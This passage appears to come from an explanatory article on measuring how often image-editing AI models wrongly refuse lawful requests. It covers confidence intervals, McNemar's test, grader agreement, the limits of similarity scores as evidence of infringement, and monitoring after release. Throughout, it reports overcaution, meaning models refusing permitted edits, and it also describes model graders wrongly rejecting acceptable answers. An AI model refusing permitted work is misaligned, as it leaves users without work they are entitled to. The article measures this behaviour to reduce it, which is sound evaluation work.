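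When there are more errors, the auditor should report a range. The Wilson interval works well for small rates and is one of the standard methods in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models. For 12 wrong refusals in 300 trials, the interval is 2.3% to 6.9%.

These calculations assume that each trial is independent. DeVilling treated the 40 requests in the control conversations as separate trials and reported that the true refusal rate could be as high as 8.8%. But the requests came from ten conversations. If the state of the conversation determines the outcome, there were only ten trials, and the same method gives an upper limit of 31%. Likewise, an auditor learns less from 20 edits of each of 15 drawings than from one edit of each of 300 drawings.

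Computing costs are small. Yang and colleagues paid about $232 to send 5,940 requests to Gemini and $65 to send the same requests to OpenAI's cheaper model. Commissioning the pictures and paying people to grade the results would cost far more.

### Comparing two versions

When a company releases a new version of its model, the auditor can run the same requests again and compare the two versions with McNemar's test. The test uses only the requests that one version got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't help to show which version is better.

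Suppose the old version wrongly refused 24 of 300 lawful requests and the new version wrongly refused 12, including six that the old version also refused. The new version therefore fixed 18 mistakes and made six new ones. If the versions were equally good, each of these 24 changes would be as likely to be a fix as a new mistake. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, would then occur about 2.3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

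The totals alone are not enough to work this out. If all 12 of the new version's mistakes had been among the old version's 24, the new version would have fixed 12 mistakes and introduced no new ones. The chance of a split that uneven is only about 0.05%.

*evalci* uses this exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 changes. For larger numbers there is a shortcut, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives as

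χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction. A result above 3.84 means that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With 60 mistakes fixed and 36 new ones, χ² is 23² ÷ 96, or about 5.5.

The same test works for languages. *IRTIQA* (2026) makes three comparisons between AI agents' handling of the same tasks in English, in Urdu and in a mixture of languages. Each extra comparison raises the chance of a false finding, so the paper uses Holm's correction. The smallest of the three p-values has to be below 1.7%, the next below 2.5% and the last below 5%, and the auditor stops at the first one that fails. Native speakers should check the translations first, because a clumsy translation could make a lawful request sound suspicious.

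### Who should grade the results

Lawyers should help write the answer key, since they can say whether a use needs permission in a given country. Artists are better able to notice that a "new" character has kept the old one's pose or linework. People who might make the request should judge whether an alternative is useful. A model can grade most of the results, but only after the auditor has compared its grades with human grades.

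Simple agreement is a poor check when most answers are the same. If two graders each approve 90% of pictures at random, they will agree 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If these graders actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

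Several model graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and models judged which of two pictures expressed a value more strongly. The models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.55, but the best model agreed with the human majority at only 0.30. The human majority called the pictures about the same in 30 of 60 pairs, while the models' majority did so in 5.

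A model used as a grader can also give sensible scores but poor yes-or-no verdicts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested one on legal questions about road signs. The model's average score out of ten was within 0.14 points of a human grader's, but the two agreed on whether an answer was right in only 32 of 49 cases. In all 17 disagreements, the person accepted an answer that the model rejected. An audit of refusals depends on yes-or-no verdicts, so close average scores would be little evidence that the grader is reliable for that task.

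Recognising an altered subject is especially difficult. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a model grader agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other in four of five picture tasks. The fifth task included 114 stick-like objects that people no longer recognised as baseball bats, and the grader labelled 53 of them as clear bats. A similar grader might reject an original character because it still detected the famous one in it.

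*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers a good procedure for checking a model grader. Two people labelled each response without seeing the grader's verdict, and a third settled their disagreements. One model grader put the original model's rate of one type of error at 45%, and another put it at 74%. The human labels gave a lower rate than either. Switching graders could therefore look like a large improvement in the model.

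*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tests a model grader for similarity between texts under EU law and finds it more reliable when similarity is very high or very low than in borderline cases. Human experts also disagree about when imitation becomes lawful pastiche, and some of that disagreement will remain. The auditor should report such cases separately instead of marking them right or wrong.

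### Why a similarity score isn't a finding of infringement

A high similarity score is not enough to prove infringement in court. In the United States, the rights holder also has to prove that the defendant had access to the work, and only similarity in the protected parts counts. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) notes that the tests for substantial similarity are vague and vary between jurisdictions. Some researchers, including Yin and colleagues, still conclude that a generated picture infringes if its similarity to a protected one passes a threshold.

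Access is rarely in doubt when a user uploads the work, so an audit of editing depends more on permission and purpose. A similarity score can't measure either, and a licensed edit may score higher than an infringing one.

Similarity scores can also reflect the wrong features. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes five AI-generated pictures that similarity measures flagged as unusually close to a religious scene by the Renaissance painter Correggio. The pictures shared its warm colours and painterly texture, but not its subject or composition.

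*CopyJudge* (2025) is designed to follow the courts' approach more closely. It breaks pictures into elements such as composition and colour, filters out the unprotected ones, and has several models debate how similar the rest are. This should reduce mistakes like the Correggio one, but the method still compares a score with a threshold, and it doesn't check for a licence.

Haviv and colleagues recommend treating benchmark results as signs of where a company should reduce risk, not as rulings on infringement. Auditors should likewise describe a character as "recognisable" in their published results, rather than calling the picture "infringing".

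### Monitoring after release

Outsiders can monitor an image tool if its outputs are public. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) did this for Grok on X, although its subject was sexualised pictures, not copyright. In a sample of 20,000 pictures from around New Year, about half showed people in minimal clothing. By mid-January, the share had fallen below 10%, which suggests that new safeguards were working on X. But Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures. Most editing services return pictures privately, so outsiders can only send their own test requests, and the company has to sample the pictures users receive.

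A company should sample refused and completed edits separately, because refusals are rare and a single random sample would contain few of them. Suppose a service refuses 40,000 edits a week and completes 1,960,000. Reviewers check 500 of the refusals and find that 300 were wrong. They also check 1,500 completed edits and find 15 that the model should have declined. Scaling up gives about 24,000 wrong refusals and 19,600 wrong compliances a week. The second figure is much less certain, because finding 15 cases in 1,500 is compatible with a weekly total anywhere from about 12,000 to 32,000.

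Reviewers will often be unable to tell whether a user had permission. They need a "can't tell" category, and the company should publish how many cases fall into it. If reviewers have to guess, the error rates will depend on how suspicious they are.

Complaints and appeals reveal cases that a random sample would miss, but like Content ID disputes, they don't give an error rate. They are most useful for improving the test. After each confirmed mistake, the company can add a matched pair that reproduces the problem with a commissioned picture, and run that pair on every later version of the model.

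Privacy limits how far this monitoring can go. Uploads include family photos, clients' unreleased products and artists' unpublished drawings. A company can learn a lot from records that contain no pictures, such as the type of edit, the model's response and whether the user appealed. When reviewers do need to see pictures, the company can ask users to opt in, hide faces irrelevant to the review, restrict access and delete the copies after a short time.

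People who agree to share their pictures may differ from those who don't. Professional artists, for example, might opt out more often because their work is confidential, and they are among the users most likely to be wrongly refused. The company can check for a difference by comparing the two groups' refusal rates, which doesn't require opening anyone's pictures.
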